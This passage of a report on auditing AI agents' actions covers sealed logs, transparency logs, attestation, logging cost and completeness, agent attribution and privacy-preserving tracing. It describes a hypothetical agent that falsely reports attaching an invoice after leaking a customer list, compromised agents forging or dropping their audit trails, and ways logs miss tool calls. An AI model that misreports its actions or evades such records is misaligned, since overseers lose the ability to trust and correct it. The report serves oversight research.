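**Merkle trees.** Hash chains are also awkward for showing a single record to an outsider. To check act-2 against h_6, the customer's lawyer would need every later record too, and in a real log those would include other people's business. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing records in pairs. Suppose the log has eight records, of which svc-1 is the sixth. The recorder hashes each record to get L1 to L8, hashes those in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, called the root. To show that svc-1 is in the tree, the company gives the lawyer the record and three other hashes: L5, L78 and L1234. The lawyer then calculates:

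```
L6    = H(svc-1)
L56   = H(L5 || L6)
L5678 = H(L56 || L78)
root  = H(L1234 || L5678)
```

If the result matches the root the recorder signed, svc-1 was in the log. This check, called an inclusion proof, takes 20 hashes instead of three for a log of about a million records, and the lawyer never sees the other records. The proof can't show that the log is complete, because a record that was never added to the tree leaves no gap in it.

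**Transparency logs.** The company could still build a new tree with a new root. To prevent this, it can register its records with a transparency log, an append-only log that somebody else runs. The company submits a signed record, or only a hash of it if the contents are private, and gets back a receipt proving that the log contains it. From then on the company can't deny that the record existed in that form. Web browsers use similar public logs to detect fraudulent website certificates.

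The log's operator could cheat by showing the regulator one history and the company another. Auditors can detect this by comparing the roots they have received. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend that anyone worried about a compromised log register with several logs and check that they agree. But a receipt does not prove that a record was unaltered before it was registered. A company that waits until the next day to register del-1 can change it first, and it can choose not to register an embarrassing record at all.

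**Attestation.** An administrator could also replace the recorder with a version that skips delegation records. Attestation is signed evidence of what software was running, and in what configuration, when the recorder wrote a record. In its stronger forms, protected hardware hashes the software and signs the hash, and a separate verifier checks whether it matches the hash of the approved version, which the altered recorder's would not.

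A match proves that the approved recorder was running, but not that the recorder is free of bugs or received true information. The draft also allows much weaker attestation, including an agent's own signed statement about itself, so an auditor has to check which kind a record has. If a record has none, the draft treats that absence as worth recording.

### A sealed record can still be false

The reminder agent reported that it had attached invoice 2208, but it had attached the customer list. The company could put the false record, act-3, in a hash chain, sign it, register it with three transparency logs and attest the software that wrote it. The record would pass every check and still be false. It might also be more dangerous, because a jury or manager who sees the cryptography may assume it guarantees that the contents are true.

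The email service's record exposes the error, so for serious actions a second record from an independent party is probably more useful than a stronger seal on the first. If the service stores a hash of the attachment, the company can automate the comparison, because the hash will match customers.xlsx on the shared drive and not the invoice.

This depends on the parties being independent. When an agent edits a file on its deployer's own computer, the deployer controls both the agent's record and the computer's. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their design fails if the operators of all the parts collude.

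An agent may also write no records at all. In *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, posted to an IETF mailing list, Sato (2026) asked how to stop a compromised agent from forging or dropping its own audit trail. He proposed a separate, attested component that writes and signs the records whatever the agent does. Sato was promoting his own draft standard, but the principle is sound, and Kühlewind and Birkholz also want an independent recorder.

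They also describe a cheaper alternative, in which each agent keeps its own store and sends its records to the stores of the agents it deals with. A company could then not delete a record of its dealings with a supplier without being noticed, because the supplier would have a copy. But the company would still keep its own agent's records, so outsiders would have to trust it more than if an independent store kept them.

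### Debugging traces and reconstructed graphs

Many companies already use part of this system for debugging. Distributed tracing follows one request through many programs, so engineers can find which one was slow or failed. Under Trace Context, a W3C web standard, each program passes on a header with a trace ID and a parent ID. Kühlewind and Birkholz would build on this by adding the identities, delegation and permissions, for which the standard header has no dedicated fields.

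Debugging also needs less complete records than an investigation does. An engineer looking for a slow database can work from one request in a hundred, so companies often keep only a sample of their traces and delete them after a few weeks. The investigator needs the trace of the particular run that leaked the list. Nian and colleagues also point out that a trace doesn't normally show what each step relied on. It would show that the reminder agent opened the spreadsheet and then sent an email, but the investigator would have to infer the connection between the two.

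A single parent ID can't fully record that connection either, because the reminder depended on both the invoice and the spreadsheet, and a record with one parent has to omit one of them. A provenance graph can include both. It represents files, programs, accounts and messages as points, with arrows showing which influenced which. Nian and colleagues likewise replace the chain of responsibility with part of a graph when several agents jointly produce an outcome.

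Investigators can also build such a graph afterwards from logs that weren't designed for it, as security teams do after break-ins. For example, an operating system's log might show that a process read customers.xlsx at 9:13 and connected to the email service at 9:14, which suggests an arrow from the file to the message.

An arrow in the graph shows only a possible connection. If the process had read 40 files that morning, the contents of any of them might have ended up in the email. A process that runs for weeks can produce thousands of arrows, and most of them will be wrong. The operating system also has no record of the employee's request, so the graph may end at a process that was working for five people at once.

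In controlled experiments, Nian and colleagues recovered some information about responsibility even without conventional logs. They add that no method can recreate evidence that nobody captured. Reconstruction is therefore a reasonable fallback, provided investigators mark which links they found in a record and which they inferred, but a company that relies on it from the start takes a considerable risk.

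### The attempt to make a standard

Records from different companies can be linked only if the companies agree on the format. Kühlewind and Birkholz published the first version of their draft in May 2026 and proposed an IETF working group called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability).

People on the mailing lists raised several problems within days. Thomas Fossati pointed out that the proposed group's work overlapped a lot with that of at least four existing groups, which work on login tokens, workload identity, transparency logs and attestation. Brooks (2026), in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, asked how users, agents and services would prove their identities. Kühlewind replied that the new group would not define its own identity system and would rely on the other groups' work. This limits the overlap, but it also means that the records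 can't be more reliable than the identities other systems supply.

Sweeney (2026), who was developing a product for delegating credentials, objected that the plan suited companies better than consumers. A consumer's agent may shop at many websites that have no OAuth login server and recognise a customer only by a cookie, a small piece of data in the browser. These websites may never see that the customer has delegated anything. Sweeney wanted a form of evidence that would also work on such sites, and guidance on delegation chains that pass through them. Kühlewind answered that combining delegation chains was out of scope, but agreed that the design should also work with systems other than OAuth.

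Sweeney had a commercial interest in the answer, but this objection seems the most serious. A company can make its own agents and connectors use one login system, but it can't make every online shop do so.

Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested a "birds of a feather" session, a meeting at which IETF participants discuss whether to take up a new subject. She expected about 100 people and wanted up to two hours. The IETF declined on 6 July, and the request's public history gives no reason.

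The session took place at the San Francisco meeting in November. The IETF's agenda allotted 90 minutes, including half an hour for open discussion of the group's scope and charter. Speakers were to present uses by consumers and by companies provisioning cloud services, but the agenda ruled out presenting particular technical solutions. The outcome is unclear, as is whether anyone objected.

Under the charter proposed in May, the group would define record formats and extensions to existing protocols, and give advice on deployment, but leave auditing policy to others. Even a finished standard would therefore not require an email service to write svc-1, or to hand it over when the customer's lawyer asks.

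## Whether logging every tool call is feasible

A shared record format won't help much if keeping the records slows agents down or costs more than anyone will pay. Neither seems to be a serious problem for a company that logs its own agents. Making sure the log is complete is harder, and so is getting people outside the company to keep one at all.

### How much logging slows an agent

Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a checkpoint between the model and its tools. For each tool call, Aegis scans the arguments for signs of an attack, applies the company's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, the whole process took a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and only about one call in a hundred took longer than 23.1 milliseconds. The model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond,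 so a user wouldn't notice the delay.

The checkpoint's false alarms could take up more time than the logging. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set, but it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 calls a day would trigger about twelve false alarms, and a human might have to clear each one.

Aegis records the program that made each call and the session it belonged to, but not the full delegation chain. In the invoice case, its records would identify the reminder agent but might not lead back to the employee. Adding the chain to each record should take very little time if the agents further up have passed it on.

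Recording without any checks is much faster. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, compared a plain log with one that uses hash chains and Merkle trees:

| | Plain log | Sealed log |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per event | 20 microseconds | 48 microseconds |
| Storage per event | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |

Every hundredth event took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder then sealed a batch and prepared to register it on a public blockchain. Most of the events were artificial. In a check on 38 real events from a coding agent, sealing added about 14 microseconds per event.

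Other prototypes gave similar results. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports 22 microseconds per event, and *CascadeLedger* (2026) reports 240 microseconds and 1,168 bytes per request. The tests used different machines and record formats, so they don't show which design is best, but all of these times are much shorter than the time the model itself takes. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), most of the delay comes from scanning content and having another model check the agent's work.

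### Does the log contain every call?

Bindschaedler and colleagues don't try to guarantee completeness, since their recorder can't log an action that bypasses it.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how complete real records are. In all sixteen agent frameworks it examined, only the harness, the program that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls, writes the record. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for one call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It lost tool calls this way, or for one similar reason, in 19 of 28 runs with one model.

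SWE-agent never carried out the rejected calls, so these gaps could hide an attempt to leak a file but not a successful leak. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

Dai and colleagues address this problem with a second recorder outside the harness. It logs all traffic between the harness and the model, the programs the agent starts, and the files it changes. To test it, they altered 66 agent records and compared each with the second recorder's log, using rules they had fixed in advance. This caught 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In a separate test, human readers who had only the agent's record noticed just 37% of alterations.

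The second log needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it was used to check, and took up 2.78 times as much in the form the researchers kept it. That seems like little extra storage for a large gain in reliability. But the tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and the agents ran in a sandbox where all outside traffic had to pass through the recorder. An agent on an employee's laptop can usually reach the internet in many ways that bypass the recorder.

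### What the scan of six projects measured

The 617 security findings that Nian and colleagues cite come from Agent Audit, a program that searches source code for known weaknesses without running the code. It rated 269 critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. Almost two thirds concerned tools that accept whatever the model sends without checking it.

This is only indirect evidence about logging, because the number of such weaknesses in a project doesn't establish whether it records its tool calls. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they measured security, but argue that a system with unchecked inputs can't produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, since an attacker who can run commands through a tool may also be able to edit the log.

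The sample is also small and includes research software, such as a simulation of characters in a small town. Dai and colleagues' survey is better evidence about logging because they looked at how the frameworks keep records.

### Identifying an agent without logs

If the logs are missing, an investigator may still be able to work out which agent wrote a text. Nian and colleagues tested a method that gives each agent a secret key, which slightly shifts its choice of words. The shifts are too small for a reader to notice, but they leave a statistical pattern that someone with the keys can detect.

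In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, it scored 21.5% to 24.5% on a different measure, attribution at the level of whole agents, while other methods scored between 0% and 4.2%. Although the method clearly outperformed the others, it isn't accurate enough for an investigator to accuse anyone based on its results.

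Even a perfect score would identify an agent, not a person. It might show that the reminder agent wrote the email, but the company would still need a delegation record to find the employee. The deployer must also have set up the keys beforehand, and the method works only on text that the model wrote. In the invoice case, the reminder's wording would carry the pattern, but the leaked spreadsheet would not.

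### How many organisations can trace their agents

The 28% figure that Surapani and colleagues cite comes from an online survey of 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, ran the survey and analysed the answers. Strata, an identity software company, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Strata sells products that trace agents, so it benefits from a low figure.

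The Cloud Security Alliance originally reported that 28% of organisations could reliably trace an agent's actions to "a human or system" in all their environments. Strata changed this to a "human sponsor" in its own summary, and Surapani and colleagues repeat that version. A company that could trace an action only to a server could have answered yes to the original question, so the share that can trace actions to a person may be below 28%.

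However, "all environments" is a demanding standard. A company might trace its most important agents well and still answer no. Many respondents also had little experience with agents. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), only 40% of the organisations had agents in production and another 31% were testing them.

Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, published in March 2026 and commissioned by a different identity company, Aembit, found that 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell an agent's activity from a human's. Both surveys suggest that tracing is uncommon, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how uncommon.

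### What a central log would cost

The CAT offers a rough price for recording and linking events on a very large scale. Dividing its first budget for 2025 by the number of events it received in 2024 gives:

```
$248 million / 154 trillion events = about $1.61 per million events
```

This calculation uses figures from two different years. The SEC notes that later cuts brought the 2025 budget down to about $188 million, which would give a price of $1.22. Neither price includes what brokers spend on their own reporting.

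The number of tool calls is harder to estimate. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. If 100 million agents each made 1,000 tool calls a day, they would make 36.5 trillion calls a year, about a quarter of the CAT's volume.

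| Step | Multiply by | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each call costs as much as a CAT event | 1 | $59 million |
| The agent and the service each keep a record | 2 | $118 million |
| A record takes 5,000 bytes instead of 500 | 10 | $1.2 billion |
| Records come in many formats and are harder to link | 3 | $3.5 billion |

The last two multipliers are guesses. The 500 bytes for an order event is an assumption. The 5,000 bytes falls between the flight recorder's 512 bytes and the roughly 13,000 bytes that *Actions with Receipts* (2026) reports for one complete execution and its receipt. No measurement supports the factor of three.

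On these assumptions, logging costs about $35 per agent per year, or a hundredth of a cent per call. Anyone who can afford to run an agent all day can probably afford that. The estimate may be too high, because longer records need more storage but don't necessarily take more work to link. The records would take up about 365 petabytes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing them for a year would cost about $90 million.

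But the estimate leaves out what deployers and services would spend on changing their software and correcting errors, which could easily exceed the cost of the database. Volume could also grow quickly. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' agents made 98 times as many tool calls in August as in January through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The CAT's planners underestimated their volume about tenfold, even though they were dealing with a mature market.

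A company that keeps its own records does not need a global database, and the amount of data it has to store is modest. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the example of a million runs a day with 1,000 recorded steps each, which would produce about half a terabyte a day at 512 bytes per step.

### How tool calls differ from orders

Tool calls differ from share orders in several ways besides being larger and messier, but the cost estimate accounts only for those two differences.

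| | US share orders | Agents' tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Exchange members and their customers | Anyone with a computer |
| What happens | A fixed list of events, such as routing or cancelling | Almost anything software can do |
| How records link | Firms must pass on order codes | Agents may pass on nothing |
| Who sets the rules | Mainly the SEC | Many governments, or nobody |
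| Clocks | Usually within 50 milliseconds of the standard | No common requirement |

The clocks are probably the easiest problem, because parent IDs already show the order of linked events.

The variety of actions is harder to handle. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) classified publicly available tools by what they let an agent do, and found that much of the recent growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. A log of such an agent might show a click at a certain point on the screen, but not that the click confirmed a payment. By contrast, a broker that cancels an order has to report it as a cancellation.

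Agents' records also often lack explicit links between related tool calls. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may use a file it created many steps earlier, while two neighbouring calls may be unrelated. The researchers' software infers the connections from file names, web addresses and other values that appear in more than one call. To test it, they have marked 234 connections by hand in ten runs, but they have not yet assessed how well it works on very long runs or large collections.

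Common logging rules could solve much of this problem, at least for a basic record of who called which service and when. Getting everyone to follow them would be harder, because agents don't have to go through an intermediary such as a broker.

### Which companies could act as brokers?

No type of company does for agents everything that a broker does for investors, but several do part of it.

Payment firms are the closest match, because banks already have to verify their customers and can refuse a suspicious payment. But they would help little in the invoice case, because nobody paid for anything. Stein describes a trial with the UK's financial authorities that tracked tools for agents' financial transactions. Regulators could use it to see that agents were starting to move money, but it counted tools and downloads, so it couldn't identify the agent behind a particular transfer.

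Model providers see a much wider range of actions, because a hosted model writes every tool call on their computers. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the provider's stored copies of all 708 exchanges with the model exactly matched the second recorder's. An investigator could therefore use such copies to check a deployer's log. But providers may not be able to tell which exchanges belong together. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic say they have no reliable way to group separate requests from a customer's agent into sessions, and can't tell whether a trade that the model ordered was carried out. And a provider sees nothing if someone runs a model on their own hardware.

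Cloud companies know who pays for a server and could record which programs it runs, much as Dai and colleagues' second recorder did. Because most traffic is encrypted, the companies would typically learn that an agent had contacted an email service but not what it sent. Their customers might also object to closer monitoring.

Large services see what happened, and they can set conditions for access. An email company could refuse messages from agents that don't supply a trace ID and a reference to a responsible account. This could have a wide effect, since the Agentic AI Foundation reports that a single email service, Resend, handled more than a million MCP tool calls in one month. But a service that did this alone might lose customers to a less demanding competitor, so the condition would probably have to apply to all large services.

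The best substitute for a broker may be a model provider and a service working together. A shared trace ID would let an investigator match the provider's record of a request to the service's record of the result. Payment firms could add stricter checks.

### Logging only consequential actions

Most tool calls do little harm even when they go wrong, so recording them all in detail may seem wasteful. Anthropic's researchers had their model, Claude, classify 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is approximate because Claude judged each call without seeing the rest of the run, and some of the calls were probably tests.

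A company can reduce the number of records it keeps by logging only some types of call. Stein estimates from downloads that the share of use going to tools that change something, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Logging only calls to those tools would therefore remove about a third of the records, and logging only irreversible calls would remove more than 99%.

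Under the second rule, the company in the invoice case would have had a record of the email but not of the reminder agent opening the spreadsheet, because reading a file changes nothing. It would have known that the list had leaked but not how the agent got it. Small actions can also add up to a large one, as when an agent copies a database one row at a time. Surapani and colleagues consider limits on such accumulated actions one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents.

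A better compromise is to keep a short record of every call and the full contents of only the consequential ones. If an ordinary call takes 500 bytes and the 0.8% that appear irreversible take 5,000 each, the average record is about 536 bytes. Under the earlier assumptions, this cuts the cost of the central log from $3.5 billion a year to about $380 million, or less than $4 per agent.

The company, not the agent, should decide in advance which tools count as consequential, since an agent that misunderstands its task may also misjudge the stakes. Payments, deletions, changes to permissions and messages to outsiders are obvious candidates. Many companies already make a similar distinction for approvals. In an April 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and had a human review riskier ones.

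## Keeping agent logs without exposing users

Even a short record of every tool call can reveal a lot about the person whose agent made the calls. The full contents of consequential calls, which a company most wants to keep, reveal more. Several techniques let an investigator trace an agent's action to a person while hiding the name from nearly everyone else. Each leaves somebody able to undo the protection, so users' privacy depends heavily on who that is.

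### What an agent's log reveals

Flanagan's traveller needs a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview their employer doesn't know about. A browsing history might show only visits to several airline websites, and an observer would have to guess the rest. The agent's log contains the traveller's aim, their constraints and what they chose to delegate, in their own words.

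*ToolMinimize* (2026) sorts the personal data found in tool calls into ten categories. These include obvious ones, such as email addresses, account numbers and medication, as well as routines, family ties and the goals that a reader could infer from the call. The paper gives inferred goals a lower sensitivity score than account numbers, which seems wrong for the job seeker, who can get a new account number from the bank but can't undo the employer finding out about the interview.

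According to Surapani and colleagues, a complete log may also hold the model's intermediate reasoning and details from its access tokens.

The simplest protection is to send less personal data to the tools an agent uses. *ToolMinimize* describes a program that sits between the model and its tools and rewrites each call to remove personal details the tool doesn't need. For example, an airline has to know that a passenger needs oxygen on board, but not the diagnosis. This is a sensible place to start, because nobody can steal data from a service that never received it. However, the interaction record still contains the user's original instruction, including any personal details in it.

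### How a trace ID joins separate records

Suppose the job seeker's agent uses three services in one run and passes each of them the trace ID run-51:

| Service | What it records under run-51 | Does it know the user's name? |
|---|---|---|
| Health website | A search about flying with a lung condition | No |
| Job board | An interview on 4 March, and a request to hide the profile from the current employer | No |
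| Airline | A flight on 3 March with oxygen on board | Yes |

None of these records is very damaging alone. But a data broker, a thief or an advertising company that works with all three sites could obtain all of them, match them by the trace ID, and connect the passenger's name in the airline's record to the lung condition and the secret interview.

The trace information sent to a single service can also reveal details of the larger job. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the trace ID shows that this job exists and roughly how big it is. The delegation chain identifies everyone who took part earlier, at least by pseudonym, and the parent IDs show how the job was organised. They note that people already use similar data from distributed tracing to profile accounts and to scout systems for attack.

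Giving each run a new trace ID limits the privacy damage to that run. The user's identifier is more dangerous because it usually stays the same, so services could use it to connect years of the user's activity.

### Why deleting the names isn't enough

The obvious way to protect users is to delete names and email addresses from a log before sharing it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where the Evidence Lives*, using 240 runs of three artificial workflows. They had planted a fault in most of the runs. An attacker with a list of 32 possible customers tried to match each run to the right one.

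Ordinary redaction software, which looks for patterns such as email addresses, left the customer identifiable in 225 runs. It missed addresses in unusual forms, such as one split over two fields. The attacker could single out the right customer in only 65 of the unredacted logs. Every unredacted log exposed that customer, but they often exposed other customers too, and redaction had removed some of these false leads.

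The redaction also removed evidence. A repair program got the right output in 140 of the 210 faulty runs with the redacted logs, and in all 210 with the full logs. With the redacted logs, it could no longer detect when an agent had processed the wrong customer's records, because it couldn't compare the customer in the request with the customer in the data.

Pseudonyms worked much better. The researchers replaced each customer's identifiers with a code that stayed the same throughout one run and changed in the next. The program again succeeded in all 210 faulty runs, and the attacker identified nobody by matching names. An investigator in the invoice case could similarly see that the spreadsheet contained customers other than the one who owed money, without learning who they were.

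But the logs still recorded how many rows each customer had. An attacker who already knew these totals could identify the customer in 97 of the 240 runs with each of the 15 methods of cleaning the log. A separate version gave the program only the results of comparisons, such as "no row belongs to the requested customer". In that version, removing seven counts stopped this attack without preventing any repairs.

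These results are encouraging but narrow. The pseudonym software and the attacker searched for the same known types of identifier, and Xu and colleagues didn't test an attacker who used an AI model to make inferences from the remaining text.

### Hashes, codes and encryption

A log can store a hash of a sensitive value instead of the value. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests doing this for an agent's tool inputs and outputs. Anyone who later obtains the original value can check it against the hash, but someone who steals only the log sees a meaningless string.

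A plain hash of an easily guessed value has the same weakness as the CAT's transformed identifiers. A thief can hash all 10,000 four-digit invoice numbers in a fraction of a second and see which result matches H("2208"). A keyed hash mixes in a secret:

```
plain hash:  H("2208")
keyed hash:  HMAC(k, "2208")
```

HMAC is a standard way to combine a key with a hash function. Someone who steals the log but not the key can't test guesses about the hashed values. HMAC doesn't protect those values from anyone who has the key, including a thief who took it along with the log. Equal values hashed with the same key produce equal hashes, so an observer can tell that two records concern the same invoice without knowing which one.

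Keying can also hinder an investigation. The employer caught the reminder agent's false report by comparing the email service's hash of the attachment with a hash of its own copy of customers.xlsx. If the hash had been keyed, the employer and the email service would both have needed the key. A plain hash is probably adequate for a large spreadsheet because nobody could guess its entire contents, although someone who already had a copy could confirm that the company had sent it.

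Identifiers can differ from one service to the next. A login server could calculate each code from the user and the service:

```
code = HMAC(k, user || service)
```

Employee-417 might then appear as u-7K2 to the email service and u-M90 to the shared drive. The two services can't match their records by these codes, though they might still match them by time, network address or payment card. The trace ID would also link the records unless someone hides it too. An investigator who needs to connect the records has to ask whoever holds *k*.

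Services that don't need to link records themselves can encrypt the trace ID to a named auditor, as Kühlewind and Birkholz propose. Each service stores an encrypted version of run-51 that only the auditor can read. The encryption has to produce different text each time, or the services could link their records by comparing the encrypted versions. This hides the connection from the services, but not from the auditor or anyone who can force the auditor to decrypt. Anyone who steals the auditor's key can read every trace ID encrypted for that key, including old ones. If the auditor loses the key, nobody can use those IDs to link the records.

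An organisation can use opaque codes to hide its internal workings from outsiders. Before an email leaves a company, for example, the company's software replaces the chain "employee-417, invoice-agent, reminder-agent" with a code such as org-x19. Only the company keeps the table that links the code to the chain. The email provider learns that the company's agents sent the message but not which employee or agents took part.

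This depends heavily on the company's honesty. It could lose the table, refuse to open it, or blame an innocent employee. Registering a keyed hash of each table entry with a transparency log when it creates the code would prevent the company from substituting another name later, but it could still refuse to reveal the entry.

### Who holds the name in the invoice case

Combining these methods can split the information needed to identify someone across organizations. Suppose the company in the invoice case uses an outside login provider. The email service records that u-7K2's agent sent the customer list, and the login provider's table links u-7K2 to employee-417 and that employee's name. An investigator who has the email must ask the provider to match that one code and show a legal right to the answer. The CAT uses a similar split, with customer codes in the database and names at the brokers.

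| Breach | What it exposes |
|---|---|
| Email service | Emails and attachments, filed under codes |
| Login provider | Names, codes, and when each person's agents asked for access to which service |
| Both | What each named employee's agents sent |

Collusion between the two firms has the same effect as a breach of both. It would take only one dishonest employee at each, and neither firm's records would necessarily show anything unusual.

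The split also fails if the message identifies the sender. If the reminder agent writes from the employee's own address, the email service already has the name, so the code hides nothing. The split is more useful when agents write from a shared address, such as the accounts department's.

Chocron and colleagues describe a way to trace an agent without giving the service any code. An authorised investigator plants a distinctive signal in something the agent will read. The model provider then searches a short period of session logs for that signal, so it doesn't have to hand over everyone's logs. In their tests, this reliably found the right session. But the agent must still be reading material the investigator can alter, so the method would be too late for an email sent yesterday.

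### China's two-agency system

The largest attempt to split knowledge about agents' owners is in China. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a national system that was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. They work for organisations that helped build or run it, and the lead author's company owns part of the joint venture that operates it. Their paper predates the launch and contains no results from actual use, but they are unusually frank about the system's weaknesses.

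A person first proves their identity, including through a face check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry sends a reference number, without the person's name, to the State Information Center, a separate government body. The person then registers each agent's public key with the Center, which issues the agent a credential. When a service requires proof, the agent can show that it was registered by a verified person or organisation without revealing which one.

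To trace an agent, an authority with legal powers compels the Center to hand over the reference number, then compels the ministry to match it to a name. Because the ministry's service holds the names and the Center holds the agent records, a thief who broke into only one of them couldn't match agents to names. A thief who broke into the Center could still see which agents belonged to the same person.

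Both bodies belong to the same state, and He and colleagues accept that no technical barrier prevents a government from compelling both. They also accept that the system does not notify the person traced. Each body may log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the two logs to check for abuse. The Center can also block all of a person's agents without knowing who the person is, and whether that person could appeal is unsettled.

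The split still protects users from the companies their agents deal with, because those companies have no names to sell or leak, but it gives a dissident much less protection. According to He and colleagues, a country should not adopt such a system unless its courts can restrain the tracing authority. They decline to judge whether China meets that condition.

Registration is voluntary, but it may not feel voluntary if most services require it. The underlying identity service had already issued digital identities to 40 million people by July 2026, according to *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年 筑牢数字屏障守护公民个人身份信息安全* (管, 2026), a Chinese news report citing the ministry's cybersecurity bureau.

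### Signatures that an authority can open

Cryptography can enforce some of what the Chinese system leaves to procedure. In a group signature scheme, an issuer admits members to a group, and each member can sign on the group's behalf. Anyone can check that some member signed, but only an authority called the opener can find out which. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025) explains that the opener also produces a proof, so others can check that it has named the right person.

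The group might consist of every user whose identity an agent provider has checked. The reminder agent would sign its request with the employee's group key, and the email service would learn only that the agent was acting for a verified user. After the complaint, the opener would identify the employee. A sound scheme prevents members from making valid signatures that the opener can't trace. It also prevents anyone from making a signature that can be traced to two different people.

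The opener could still secretly identify everybody. Splitting issuing and opening between separate organisations limits what either can do alone, but Krenn, Samelin and Slamanig (2025) show that this takes careful design. They list eight security properties for such a scheme and prove that none of them follows from the other seven. A designer who checks only that signatures are anonymous and traceable may therefore miss a way for a corrupt opener to cheat.

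Threshold opening divides the opener's power among several parties. The basic idea is secret sharing, which works with very small numbers. Suppose the secret key is 6 and any two of three parties should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random number, say 3, and puts both into the equation of a line, keeping only the remainder after division by 11:

```
f(x) = 6 + 3x  (mod 11)

court:            f(1) = 9
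login provider:   f(2) = 12 = 1  (mod 11)
privacy charity:  f(3) = 15 = 4  (mod 11)
```

Two points determine a line, so any two parties can work out where it crosses zero. For instance, the court and the login provider can calculate:

```
slope  = 1 - 9 = -8 = 3  (mod 11)
secret = 9 - 3 = 6
```

On its own, the court knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 9. The slope could be any number from 0 to 10, and each would give a different secret, so the court learns nothing about the key from its share.

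Real keys are much larger, and a good system never reassembles the key, because whoever held it could open every signature. Instead, each party uses its share to partly decrypt the one record under investigation, and the results combine to reveal the name. The system fails to protect users if two of the three parties collude. It also can't support legitimate investigations if two of them lose their shares or refuse to cooperate.

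*VeilAudit* (2025) uses threshold encryption to protect the identities of people who move money between blockchains. Each identity stays encrypted under a shared key until someone authorises its decryption. *Frontdoors, Not Backdoors* (Mishra, Chevalley and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system for national digital IDs. Every time a user presents a credential, their phone attaches an encrypted copy of their identity. Decrypting that copy involves the police, a judicial body and a privacy organisation. The privacy organisation can detect and block misuse even if the other two collude. In a prototype, the system added only 13% to 16% to the user's computation.

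Neither design is meant for AI agents, although an agent could present such a credential. He and colleagues concede that threshold opening resists abuse better than their own system. They rejected it because China would have had to rebuild its national identity service, and because they thought the state would probably appoint the holders of the key shares anyway. The second concern is fair, since dividing a key among three parties achieves little if all three answer to the same person.

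### Data minimisation and retention in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what an agent's log may contain. An organisation may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation), and may keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires (storage limitation). The regulation doesn't set a retention period, so the organisation has to choose one and be able to justify it.

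Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has applied these principles to agents in a guide, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). According to Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*, the guide recommends limiting logs, replacing names with pseudonyms and setting retention periods. Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance* adds that people's rights to see, correct or erase their data can extend to an agent's logs, and that excessive logging can become intrusive monitoring. This matters most at work, where a log kept to investigate leaks could also show a manager how each employee spends the day.

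Retention periods have to match across organisations. If the email service keeps its records for a year but the login provider deletes its table after 90 days, the codes in the older emails can no longer be traced to anyone. The company might reasonably keep routine contents for a few weeks and the short records and table for longer, unless another law sets a minimum.

The GDPR still covers a log after names are replaced with codes, at least for anyone who can match the codes to names. In *EDPS v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the same data may not count as personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. An email service that held only codes might try to rely on this ruling, but would struggle if the emails contained names.

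A government that wanted every service to keep agents' records for investigators would face further legal limits. In the US, the dispute over collecting everyone's share orders centered on the Fourth Amendment. EU courts would probably rely on a series of judgments about telephone and internet records. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down a directive that required telecoms companies to store records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it held that governments generally can't require blanket retention of traffic and location data to fight crime, though they may for a limited time during a serious threat to national security.

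The court has been more lenient about data that only identifies people. The 2020 judgment allowed general retention of users' civil identities. In 2024, the court let France use stored internet addresses to identify suspected copyright infringers, provided companies kept the addresses strictly separate from data that would reveal details of people's private lives.

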